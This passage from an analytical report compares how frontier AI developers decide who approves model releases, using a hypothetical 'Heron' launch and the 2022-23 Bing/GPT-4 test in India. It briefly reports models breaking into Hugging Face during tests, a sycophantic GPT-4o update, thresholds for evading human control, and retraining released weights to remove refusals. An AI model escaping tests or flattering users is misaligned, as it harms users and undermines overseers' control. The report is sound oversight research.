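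The committee might instead have asked for two more weeks of tests, but under the rule against filibusters, the chief executive would not have had to wait for the results.

The board is the other body that can still stop Heron before Tuesday, but nobody is required to tell the directors that the chief executive has rejected the committee's advice. A committee member would have to call a director on Monday afternoon, and enough directors would have to be willing to meet that night and overrule the chief executive on a technical question. If the directors don't hear about it until Wednesday, they can only order Heron's withdrawal.

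### Heron under Anthropic's rules

Now suppose Fellgate has copied Anthropic's policy and given its chief risk officer the RSO's duties. The biologist's finding goes into the risk assessment, and the six senior staff add their view that Fellgate should wait. They still cannot block the launch, but on Monday morning two people must approve it.

On the natural reading of the policy, Heron does not launch if the risk officer refuses to sign off. The officer can refuse if unconvinced that the safeguards are adequate, without having to prove that an attack is likely. The refusal does not require a majority or a director's intervention.

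The chief executive could then try to change the officer's mind, perhaps by accepting the limited release to forty laboratories. Changing the policy is also possible, but it requires the officer's cooperation and the board's approval, so it is slow and may meet the same refusal. The chief executive could also claim that Heron is not a "relevant" release, but the officer decides what counts as relevant. Finally, the chief executive could appoint a different risk officer, which the policy does not rule out. If the chief executive has that power, this could take less than a day.

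If the risk officer sides with the chief executive, the advisers are overruled, as they were under OpenAI's rules, and Heron launches on Tuesday with both executives' signatures on the approval. The board may see the advisers' objections later, because internal feedback is sent with a Risk Report, and a couple of hundred employees will also be able to read the report. This could embarrass both executives, but customers would already have the model.

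The second signature helps only if its holder is willing to disagree with the chief executive and can keep the job afterwards. Anthropic's choice of co-founders probably helps with both, since a co-founder is harder to intimidate or dismiss than a recently hired compliance manager. But co-founders also tend to own large stakes in their companies, which gives them a financial reason to want the launch.

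### Whether one executive should decide

The usual argument for a single decision-maker starts with speed, because AI companies sometimes have to act within hours. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it had concluded "last night" that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra. A committee that needed notice, a quorum and a vote might have taken another week.

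Speed is a better argument for letting one person stop a release than for letting one person approve it. If several people each have a veto, any of them can stop a launch as quickly as a lone chief executive could. Their vetoes can slow approval, but the delay mostly does commercial harm. An exception would be if Fellgate needed to replace Heron with a safer version while attackers were exploiting the old one, when waiting for a second signature could do real harm. A company could cover such cases with a narrow emergency rule. OpenAI evidently considers vetoes workable, since its guidelines for training runs give one to each of several senior leaders.

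The stronger argument for giving one person final sign-off is that it makes responsibility clear. When a committee approves a release that goes wrong, each member can say that the others seemed confident. Two signatories may each have relied on the other to read the documents closely. A chief executive who alone accepts the risk can't shift the blame to anyone else, and knowing this beforehand may encourage some care.

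But executives can be held personally accountable only if people can find out who decided. OpenAI's chief executive may designate someone else to decide, and Appendix B does not require the company to name that person. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI had not said who made the August decision on Astra. The company's account of the sycophantic update to GPT-4o likewise attributed the launch only to "we". People inside OpenAI presumably know who approved what, but the public has had to accept the concentration of power there without the personal accountability that is supposed to justify it.

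The main objection to giving the chief executive the decision is that the same person is responsible for revenue. Delaying Heron by a month would reduce Fellgate's sales this quarter. An attack carried out using Heron may never happen, and if it does, people outside the company will suffer most of the harm and investigators may never trace it to the model. This can affect even an honest chief executive's decision, because the evidence is usually ambiguous and it is easy to find the convenient interpretation more persuasive. The chief executive could also lose the company in a disaster, but that is a weak deterrent when the risk from any single launch looks small.

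There is some evidence that Anthropic does not always give in to commercial pressure. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company has "at many points" given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that in the same month he announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The pause is stronger evidence than a chief executive's description of the company's past, because pausing releases while preparing to sell shares to the public is an expensive way to look responsible.

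Still, it shows only what one chief executive chose to do in one month. The Responsible Scaling Policy lets Anthropic pause in any circumstances, but it would also let a less cautious successor end the pause if the RSO agreed, and an approval rule has to work under that successor too.

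## Sign-off by councils and senior managers at other developers

OpenAI and Anthropic specify which officeholders approve a release. Most other developers assign the decision to a council or to senior leadership, or don't assign it to anyone in particular. Google is the most important of these developers because its Gemini models compete directly with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Its rules are now less specific about who decides than they used to be.

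### Google's councils

Under version 2.0 of Google's safety framework (February 2025), Google would draw up a response plan if tests suggested that a model was approaching a dangerous level of ability. "Appropriate corporate governance bodies such as" the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council "and/or" the Trust & Compliance Council would then review and approve the plan. Any of the three councils could in principle have blocked a plan by refusing to approve it. But Google could choose which council received the plan, and the words "such as" let it choose a different body.

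The first two councils belong to Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and the third belongs to Google. According to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page, co-founder Shane Legg leads the AGI Safety Council. The council deals with extreme risks from future artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work, and works closely with the Responsibility and Safety Council.

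Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the current version, is dated 17 April and names no council. It allows the external release of a model that has reached a threshold "only after the appropriate governance function determines the residual risk to be acceptable". That function could be a council, a department or one executive. Google lists a new description of its internal governance structure among the changes, but the description is three sentences long and mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews "with escalation procedures to ensure appropriate oversight".

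*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a GovAI staff member, welcomes several other changes but calls the governance section thin. It points out that Google does not explain who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree. Whoever performs the governance function can presumably block a release by finding the risk unacceptable, but a senior executive might be able to overrule that finding or take the question to a body more likely to approve the release.

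Google's framework is more precise about when the function has to act, and it sets two tiers of threshold. A model at a Critical Capability Level could contribute to severe harm if it had no safeguards, and one at the lower Tracked Capability Level could contribute to "significant" harm. A model below both tiers automatically counts as acceptable, so the people who interpret its capability tests in effect make the decision.

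Google also requires the function's approval for some internal uses, which OpenAI's framework does not clearly require. A model needs this approval only if it reaches a threshold for AI research or for evading human control and will be put to a high-risk use, such as automating AI research or building internal security systems. A model that reaches only the biological weapons threshold does not need this approval for internal use.

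### Gemini 4 Argon

Google released Gemini 4 Argon in two steps. Riley (2026) reported the limited release on 30 September 2026 in *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders*. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 13 October in *Gemini 4 Argon*. Someone at Google therefore approved Argon for outside use at least twice in two weeks.

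Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and includes independent outside testing for the first three. It also reports that Argon had not significantly accelerated AI research from end to end, although some parts of that research were becoming automated. This finding matters to the approval because a model reaches one of Google's Critical Capability Levels if it has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate.

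### Heron under Google's rules

Suppose Fellgate has copied Google's framework. Heron has reached the biological weapons threshold, so it needs a safety case and a finding that its residual risk is acceptable. The biologist's discovery about attackers with several accounts goes into the file on Friday.

The first dispute could be about who should read the file. The safety committee thinks it is the appropriate governance function, while the chief executive prefers the compliance department, which has approved every release so far. The published text doesn't settle this. Fellgate may have an internal rule that does, but outsiders could not tell whether anyone had followed it.

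The second dispute would be about Fellgate's competitor, which launched a similar model last week. Under Google's rules, reviewers may consider whether another public model has reached the same threshold with less effective safeguards. If it has, releasing Heron is less likely to add much risk. The chief executive can therefore cite the competitor's launch as a safety reason to release Heron, as well as a commercial one. The argument may be correct, since an attacker would probably use the model with weaker safeguards. But the competitor could make the same argument about Heron when it releases its next model.

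A limited release would be easier to approve, because Google may skip the usual capability assessment for small, private releases if the governance function finds the residual risk acceptable. A release to forty vetted laboratories might qualify, though the framework's example is "a small number of trusted testers".

### Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42

Meta's current document is version 2 of its Advanced AI Scaling Framework, dated 7 April 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies on safety, Meta promises to publish a preparedness report for each frontier release, explaining why it went ahead and why it considers the safeguards adequate. Employees can report breaches to "the internal governance function, Chief AI Officer, and Director of Alignment and Risk". They probably have some influence over releases, but receiving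 complaints is different from approving models. If the Chief AI Officer also runs the model programme, as the title suggests, a complaint about a rushed launch could go to the person responsible for it.

Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, from February 2025, is clearer. Staff send their assessments and a recommendation to the executive officers responsible for the company's AI governance programme, who make the final decision or delegate it. The recommendation has to argue that the model's benefits outweigh the residual risk. Microsoft thus separates the people who make the case for a release from those who accept it. But because the officers can delegate, the decision could end up much lower in the company. (Microsoft also once shared a release board with OpenAI.)

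Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework, also from February 2025, gives the decision to senior leadership. When a model crosses a threshold, the evaluation team reports it to the chief security officer, legal counsel and the senior vice president in charge of the model's developers. Senior leaders must then approve the safeguards before deployment. The senior vice president is responsible for getting the model built, and the security officer and legal counsel are better placed to object.

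The Emirati company G42 comes closest to having a council with a published membership. Its framework, from the same month, sets up a Frontier AI Governance Board made up of the Chief Responsible AI Officer, the Head of Responsible AI, the Head of Technology Risk and the General Counsel. None of those titles suggests responsibility for sales. But the Head of Responsible AI presumably reports to the Chief Responsible AI Officer, so the board may have fewer than four independent opinions. The board's stated role is to oversee frontier models and review risk assessments, which is weaker than an explicit power to approve each release.

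xAI, now SpaceXAI, published its Risk Management Framework on 20 August 2025. The company said it intended to assign an owner to each main risk. METR found that xAI relied more heavily on numerical benchmarks than most developers did. A numerical limit can work without much of a committee if crossing it automatically stops the release. According to the Future of Life Institute, however, xAI had no procedure that connected a crossed threshold to a decision about deployment.

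### Chinese developers

DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had not published their own safety frameworks when the institute finished collecting evidence in June 2026. They had signed a shared set of Chinese industry commitments, last updated in July 2025. One of the commitments includes "clear accountability assignments", but as part of responding to security incidents rather than approving releases.

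Z.ai told the institute that its Safety Center had more than ten technical staff, who work on immediate product safety, such as blocking attempts to get around a model's refusals. Alibaba Cloud splits safety work between the team that builds its Qwen models and a company-wide security team. Either company may have a strict internal approval process, but without a published rule, outsiders cannot check whether a particular release followed it.

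### Who decides at each developer

The table compares the published rules. "Not stated" means the developer's framework does not assign the power, though the board may still have it under company law. The last column covers only vetoes and overrides, so it leaves out cases where the usual decision-maker chose to delay a release.

| Developer and date of rules | Recommends | Decides | Can veto | Can override | Person named? | Known veto or override on safety grounds |
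|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or designee | Not stated | Board | Office only | None public |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | In-house experts | Chief executive and RSO | RSO, by implication; board and LTBT in some cases | Not stated | Offices only | None public |
| Google, April 2026 | Not stated | "Appropriate governance function" | Not stated | Not stated | No | None public |
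| Meta, April 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | None public |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Staff | Executive officers or delegates | Not stated | Not stated | Offices only | None public |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Evaluation team reports | Senior leadership | Not stated | Not stated | No | None public |
| xAI, August 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | No | None public |
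| G42, February 2025 | Not stated | Governance board oversees; final approval unclear | Not stated | Not stated | Offices only | None public |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud | No framework | No framework | No framework | No framework | No framework | None public |

The empty last column is weak evidence that nobody ever objects. If an officer persuades a chief executive to wait, there may be nothing to announce, and a company has little reason to publicise an argument among its executives. But the empty column means outsiders have to judge almost all of these powers from their wording.

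### What the ratings measure

Two groups have tried to grade that wording. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks for the nonprofit SaferAI. They used 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. The governance criteria include whether a company assigns an owner to each risk and whether it has a risk committee of managers and a protocol for go/no-go decisions.

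Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, and Cohere the lowest, at 8%. The median score for governance was 20%, but a company that copied the best existing practice on every governance criterion would have scored 75%. That gap was wider than in any other part of the study, so developers could improve their rules a good deal by borrowing from one another.

Anthropic scored 75% on whether it has a dedicated executive risk officer. G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25% for mentioning a similar role without much detail, and the other eight companies scored zero. Seven of the twelve scored zero on whether they involve internal auditors. The researchers found it unclear who made the final decision or held a veto, and noted that phrases such as "as appropriate" left companies free to decide case by case.

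These scores measure what companies have written, and the researchers acknowledge that practice may differ. They also scored whether a commitment existed, not how good it was, so Fellgate could raise its score just by announcing a chief risk officer, even one who doesn't read reports in full. A company whose head of security regularly talks the chief executive out of bad launches would get no credit for it unless the role was written down. Google's councils may still meet as they did in 2025, even though the current framework no longer names them.

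Written rules are still worth scoring, because an informal check can disappear when one person leaves, and outsiders can't complain that a company broke a rule it never published. A low score is therefore a good reason to doubt that a check would survive a change of management, but it is weak evidence of how carefully the company approved its last model.

The newer index from the Future of Life Institute, published in July 2026, has no separate score for decision authority. It includes risk governance in a broader grade for safety frameworks, and its expert reviewers chose their own weights. A company could therefore lose marks for vague thresholds even if it was clear who made its decisions. For safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C-, and xAI a D. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D-, and DeepSeek and Mistral each received an F.

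In its written recommendations, the institute urged Google DeepMind to establish clear decision-making authority and appoint an executive risk officer, because it was unclear which internal body could halt a deployment independently of the executives. It also urged OpenAI to stop its leadership from overriding the Safety Advisory Group, which would give the group the power to decide rather than only advise.

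### What councils gain and lose

The best argument for a council is that no single executive knows enough. To judge the hole in Heron's monitoring, Fellgate needs a biologist to say whether the separate answers add up to a weapon, a fraud specialist to say how easily an attacker can open more accounts, and perhaps a lawyer to say what the company may do with customers' data to link those accounts. A chief risk officer could consult all three, but would have to know which questions to ask. On a council, the specialists can question each other and raise points the officer might not have asked about.

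Councils also tend to outlast their members. Anthropic's first RSO held the job for about a year. When one officer replaces another, the new one may have only a written record of why a risk was accepted, whereas most of a council's members will remember the argument. A chief executive who wants a different answer also has to replace several people instead of one. This protection is much weaker if the same executive appoints them all, as at OpenAI.

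The drawback of sign-off by a council is that no one person has to answer for the decision. How serious this is depends on the voting rule, which developers rarely publish. If Fellgate's council has nine members and must be unanimous, the biologist has a veto, but under majority rule the biologist can lose by five votes to four, and the chief executive will hear only that the council approved Heron. Many committees never vote. Instead, the chair sums up the discussion, and members who are unsure have to decide on the spot whether to object in front of their colleagues.

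Escalation can weaken a council further by leaving it to decide only the cases its members agree on. Google's framework mentions escalation procedures without describing them, but companies usually refer disagreements to someone more senior. If the council split over Heron and referred it to the chief executive, the decision would rest with the executive who wants the launch.

A council can avoid some of this by publishing its membership, recording each member's vote and requiring one member to sign for the outcome. The signatory would then have a reason to read page 41, and the biologist's dissent would stay on record by name. None of the developers in the table has published rules that require all three.

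## Boards and trusts that can delay or overturn a release

Fellgate's board could stop Heron even if every executive and council below it had approved the launch. Company law gives almost any board that power, but Fellgate's would struggle to use it by Tuesday.

The directors would need to hear of the biologist's finding in time, and they would also need advice from someone who does not work for the chief executive. If a director asks on Monday night how easily an attacker could open several accounts, and only the launch team can answer, the director must either trust that team or vote against the launch on a hunch. The directors must also be free to refuse. A director who runs one of Fellgate's largest customers, or who fears that the chief executive would resign and take half the staff along, has a strong reason to let the launch go ahead.

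OpenAI and Anthropic have each set up a body that could help delay or overturn a release. At OpenAI, a committee of directors can halt a release. At Anthropic, a group of trustees chooses directors, who can give orders to the executives.

### OpenAI's board before the restructuring

In December 2023, a month after its board briefly dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI wrote into its safety rules that leadership would make each decision and the board could reverse it. This was an override rather than a veto, though a news report at the time was headlined *OpenAI Grants Board Veto Power* (2023).

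Under an earlier version of OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group would send its reports to leadership and the board "concurrently". Directors who saw a report when the chief executive did could reverse a decision before launch, so their override would work much like a veto. The 2025 version drops the commitment to simultaneous delivery. It gives the directors' Safety and Security Committee (SSC) "visibility into processes" and lets it demand reports, but that power helps only if its members know there is something to ask about.

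The board had set up that committee in May 2024. At first the committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and its members included Altman (OpenAI, 2024), so the chief executive was helping to oversee his own decisions.

Altman left the committee in September 2024, when its powers grew. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) named Zico Kolter, head of Carnegie Mellon University's machine learning department, as the new chair. The other members were Quora chief executive Adam D'Angelo, retired general Paul Nakasone, and former Sony general counsel Nicole Seligman. Company leaders would brief the committee on the safety tests for major releases. The committee would, "along with the full board", have authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with any safety concerns. This wording left it unclear whether the committee could delay a release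 if the rest of the board disagreed.

### The terms agreed with the attorneys general

OpenAI began as a nonprofit that later set up a business under its control. In October 2025 it turned the business into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, and renamed the nonprofit the OpenAI Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation owned 26% of the company when the restructuring closed, but special voting rights let it appoint and replace all the company's directors.

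The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, reviewed the plan. They agreed not to oppose it after OpenAI made a series of promises, several of which concern releases. OpenAI's memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General (2025) contains the most detailed public account of the committee's powers:

- The committee belongs to the Foundation, not the company. It oversees safety and security practices in both the development and the deployment of models.
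- It can require measures to reduce risk, including halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- The company and the Foundation must sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
- The chair may not be a director of the company, but can attend all its board meetings and receives the information its directors receive.

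The second power is the most useful in a dispute. If Fellgate had such a committee, the chief executive could not end the argument by pointing out that Heron had met the framework's requirements.

Another term requires the company's own directors to consider only OpenAI's mission on safety and security issues, and to ignore the financial interests of stockholders. A director who votes to delay a model for safety reasons therefore does not have to justify the lost revenue. The term also rules out profit as a reason to launch, but a director could still support an earlier release if they sincerely believed it would serve the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

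Delaware secured similar promises, including advance notice of significant changes in governance, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Critics disagreed about the value of these promises. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory", saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). A coalition that had campaigned against the restructuring called the outcome contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but substantially better than the original proposal, partly because the Foundation could halt a release (Not For Private Gain, *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring*, 2025).

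The committee's powers are harder to remove than a promise in a safety framework. The memorandum ends only if both sides agree in writing, and a court in San Francisco would settle disputes. The Foundation must notify California's attorney general before making any material change to the committee's powers, but it does not need the attorney general's consent. The Foundation's board granted the committee its authority in a September 2024 resolution and could presumably narrow it.

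OpenAI has not published that resolution or the contract between the Foundation and the company. It also has not explained what it counts as a "safety and security" matter, as the same coalition pointed out in a later report, Not For Private Gain (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a major release needs the committee's approval or can go ahead unless the committee objects. If Fellgate's committee failed to meet before Tuesday, Heron could launch only under the second rule.

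In an interview published by Fortune (2025), Kolter said the committee's job covered "the entire swath of safety and security issues", not only threats to humanity's existence. On his reading, the committee could probably have acted on a problem such as the sycophantic update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI's framework for catastrophic risks did not cover.

### Who sits on the committee

Kolter still chairs the committee. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano to it. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. If nobody else has joined or left since 2024, the committee has five members. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman also sit on the company's board, while Kolter and Christiano attend board meetings without a vote.

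Most of the committee's members also help run the business whose releases it can halt. The overlap is greater on the Foundation's full board, where Kolter and Christiano appear to be the only two of eleven directors without a seat on the company's board. OpenAI says that sharing directors avoids "fragmented governance". The argument has some merit, since directors who attend the company's meetings will hear about a launch early. But directors who have backed a launch date at the company's board meeting are unlikely to reverse that decision at the Foundation's. The memorandum's main remedy is annual training for directors on their duties to each organisation.

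OpenAI had promised that by late October 2026 a second director would serve only on the Foundation's board. Christiano's appointment clearly satisfies Delaware's version of the promise, which requires two directors, including the committee's chair, who are not on the company's board. California's version is less clear because it refers to a "current" Foundation director. If that means someone who was already a director in October 2025, Christiano does not count, and one of the directors who serve on both boards should have left the company's board. That would have reduced the overlap between the boards, which Christiano's appointment did not do.

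Christiano has one vote on the committee, but he is still a significant addition because he can question technical evidence without relying on the company's staff to interpret it. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at roughly 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and called these figures subjective.

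### How the committee has used its power

No developer has announced that a board or committee vetoed a release on safety grounds, but testimony suggests that OpenAI's committee has come close. Kolter testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that the committee had at other times asked for more data before its final review, which also delayed a model, and that the company had not pushed back.

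Kolter's account is the best public evidence that a board-level body can delay a frontier release, and it partly answers Weissman. But the public does not know which models the committee delayed, for how long, or why. Kolter was also describing his own committee, in a trial about whether OpenAI had stayed true to its mission. A request that the company accepts without argument does not show what would happen if the chief executive refused.

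Kolter's mention of a "final review" suggests that the committee examines at least some models shortly before launch. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, says the committee makes the final decision on releases such as Astra, but OpenAI's framework gives that decision to the chief executive. The likeliest explanation is that the chief executive must approve a release and the committee can still stop it.

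The committee's access to information is more doubtful. Not For Private Gain reconstructed the events before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders traced suspicious activity to an internal test but advised that stopping the test "was not required". On 4 July the models crashed an internal server. The company patched it and restarted the cybersecurity tests three days later. The coalition could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about any of this. The committee's authority covers development as well as release, so it could probably have intervened in June if it had known. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing the investigation.

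The coalition also found no public evidence that the committee, whose members are part-time directors, had any staff of its own. The memorandum requires the company to supply the Foundation, free of charge, with the staff and research access it reasonably needs, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. The committee could therefore probably get its own engineers if that board asked for them. But Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the same trial that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

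The committee has no staff of its own, so it depends on employees who are willing to speak up. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, who then wrote to the committee and two other internal bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they argued that OpenAI's handling of their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns. Their account is disputed, but if they are right about the effect on their colleagues, the committee will hear less about problems that managers would prefer to keep quiet.

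Some directors also have commercial ties to OpenAI. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are large enough customers for OpenAI to profile on its website. Neither is known to sit on the safety committee, but both have votes on the Foundation's board, which controls the committee's powers.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's trustees influence releases less directly, by choosing some of the company's board members. The original arrangement, from 2023, had five trustees serving one-year terms and electing their successors. Christiano was one of the first five, so he has served on the oversight bodies of both companies.

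The trust's main power is to elect and replace directors. It was designed to control more board seats over several years, until it could elect a majority.

Suppose Fellgate had such a trust, and its trustees learned on Monday of the gap in Heron's monitoring. They could urge the directors they had elected to act, but those directors would not have to obey. If they refused, the trustees could replace them, and the new directors could then vote with the rest of the board to order a delay. This would take weeks, and Heron launches on Tuesday, so the trustees would be more likely to affect the next launch.

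The trustees can block a release directly only when the case for it relies heavily on comparing it with other AI systems, because Anthropic's policy then requires their approval.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave the trustees more access to information. They can now request an external review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic must brief them regularly and get their approval for its choice of external reviewers. The approval power is probably the most important of these, because a company that chooses its own reviewer can choose a lenient one. In this respect the trustees may be better placed than OpenAI's committee, which has no publicly known right to commission outside experts.

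The new powers still do not let the trustees stop a release. A review may begin after customers have the model, and Anthropic does not have to withdraw the model if the review is critical. The board could also remove these powers over the trustees' objections, because it only has to consult the trust before amending the policy.

### Whether the trust is powerless

The most serious criticism of the trust is that a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change it and its powers without the trustees' agreement. When Anthropic announced the arrangement, it did not say how large that supermajority had to be. If investors holding most of the shares disliked what the trustees were doing, they might be able to take away the trustees' power to elect directors.

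Anthropic argues that the trust is an experiment and that the company needed a way to correct design mistakes. It also said that the required majority would rise as the trust gained power. That is a reasonable argument for having an escape clause, but not for keeping its terms secret, since nobody can judge how secure the trustees are without knowing what majority is required.

Critics also complained that the trustees hardly used their power. More than a year after the trust began, it had appointed only one director, although it could by then have chosen three of the five. It was also down to three trustees, none with technical expertise in AI. The complaint about appointments is now largely out of date, because the trustees have since appointed more directors, including Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. In April 2026 they appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of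 the drug company Novartis, giving directors chosen by the trust a board majority.

It is less clear what that majority would be willing to do. In a 2024 interview, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, said that directors chosen by the trust owe stockholders the same duties as any other director. The interviewer concluded that they probably could not do anything as drastic as OpenAI's board did when it dismissed Altman. This seems too pessimistic legally, given the business judgment rule and Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation. Israel's view could still matter in practice if the company's lawyers give directors the same advice before a vote.

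The trust can therefore influence Anthropic slowly and indirectly, by affecting who runs the company over several years. It would probably not help in a dispute about next week's launch unless the trustees had already chosen directors who were prepared to act.

### Stopping a release and reversing one

If Fellgate's board stops Heron on Monday, the company loses some sales and may fall behind its competitor, but few people outside the company will notice. If the board waits until nine days after the launch, a hospital might have connected Heron to its records system and a software company might have rebuilt its product around it. Withdrawing Heron would then harm customers who did nothing wrong. Attackers would also learn from the withdrawal that Fellgate had found a weakness worth looking for.

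The directors are also likely to demand stronger evidence after a launch than before it. Before a launch, they can justify a delay on the grounds that nobody has shown the safeguards to be adequate. Afterwards, with customers complaining, somebody will ask for proof that Heron has hurt anyone. The biologist has no such proof, and may never get it if attackers are careful.

Existing customers limit a company's choices after a release, as Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, shows. The policy was written to prevent catastrophes, but it was also designed to avoid fully withdrawing a model if possible. If a released model turned out to be more dangerous than tests had shown, Anthropic would stop offering it to new customers and check how existing ones were using it. In an emergency, it would quickly add the minimum safeguards needed to keep serving existing customers responsibly.

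Overriding a release after launch is still useful when the company runs the model on its own servers and has a good replacement ready. For example, OpenAI could quickly reverse the sycophantic update to GPT-4o because most users lost nothing they wanted to keep. A veto before launch also cannot help with problems that appear only once millions of people use a model.

Overriding a release achieves very little once a company has published the model's weights, so the board's last real chance to act is before the upload. Fellgate could delete the download page, but copies would remain on other people's computers. Anyone with a copy could retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests, and Fellgate's account monitoring would not detect this.

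In July 2025, OpenAI postponed a model with downloadable weights to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas (OECD, *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, 2025). It was the model's second delay. OpenAI has not said whether this delay was one of the two that Kolter's committee formally requested.

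## Approval rules tested at OpenAI, 2022 to 2023

Two years before it had a safety framework, OpenAI had a Deployment Safety Board with the power to approve releases. It shared the board with Microsoft, its partner and biggest investor. The board was formally stronger than today's Safety Advisory Group, because the two companies needed its approval and not just its advice. Former staff and directors have since described three occasions in 2022 and 2023 when someone bypassed the board or misreported its decisions. OpenAI's directors found out late and mostly by chance. By November 2023 they no longer trusted their chief executive and dismissed him, but he returned five days later.

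### What needed the board's approval

Microsoft (2023) said in a statement for that year's AI safety summit in Britain that it and OpenAI had set up the board's processes in 2021, before any law required them. The companies agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that crossed one needed a review before its first release or its use in a later product. Staff prepared files for the board on how they had identified, measured and reduced the risks. Microsoft then ran its own safety review of the finished product.

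OpenAI (2023) said in its own statement for the summit that the board "approves decisions by either party" to deploy models above the threshold, so each company had given the other a say over its launches. The board dealt only with deployment, not with whether to train a model. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was the first model above the threshold.

Neither company named the board's members in these statements or explained how they voted. They also didn't say what would happen if the board refused approval, or if a launch went ahead without being submitted to it. If the two companies' representatives disagreed, the release might have stopped, or the two chief executives might have settled the matter themselves.

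The reviews seem to have been fairly improvised. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who was then an OpenAI director, said in a deposition that the board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to Lopatto (2026). But there is no public record of the board refusing a release, and in the best-documented failure, Microsoft did not ask the board until after the release.

### The test in India

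In late 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of Bing on users in India. One of them complained about the chatbot's behaviour on 23 November, according to Fortune (2023). The complaint went largely unnoticed elsewhere until February 2023, when the public version told New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that its name was Sydney and that it loved him. Microsoft said at the time that the Indian tests had used "earlier models", Semafor reported.

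The missing approval became public in June 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had left OpenAI two months earlier, told Roose (2024) that some of his colleagues believed the Indian test had used GPT-4, months before the model's release. He had heard that Microsoft did not get the safety board's approval before the test. He also said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from rolling it out more widely.

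Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw denied this, saying the tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. After the article appeared, Shaw said that "after more research" Microsoft had found that Bing did run a small trial with an early version of what became GPT-4. He said the safety board had not reviewed the trial beforehand but had approved it later.

Kokotajlo's account was second-hand, but Microsoft's admission settles the main point, since the company had every reason to keep denying it. It is less clear how formal the board was at the time. Shaw said a "predecessor" of the board had approved Microsoft's first GPT-4 release in early 2023, which is hard to reconcile with what the company had said earlier, that the joint board's processes dated from 2021.

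OpenAI advised against the GPT-4 test in India, but Microsoft went ahead, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarises a 2026 New Yorker investigation. Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* relayed a similar 2023 report about the chatbot's wider launch. If both reports are right, OpenAI had a veto but only gave advice when its largest investor wanted to launch.

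The test probably did little harm. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's team preparing for artificial general intelligence, testified about it in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. She said the model had not posed a huge risk but that OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

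By that standard, the later approval was a bad precedent, because it showed Microsoft that skipping the review cost nothing.

### The three GPT-4 features

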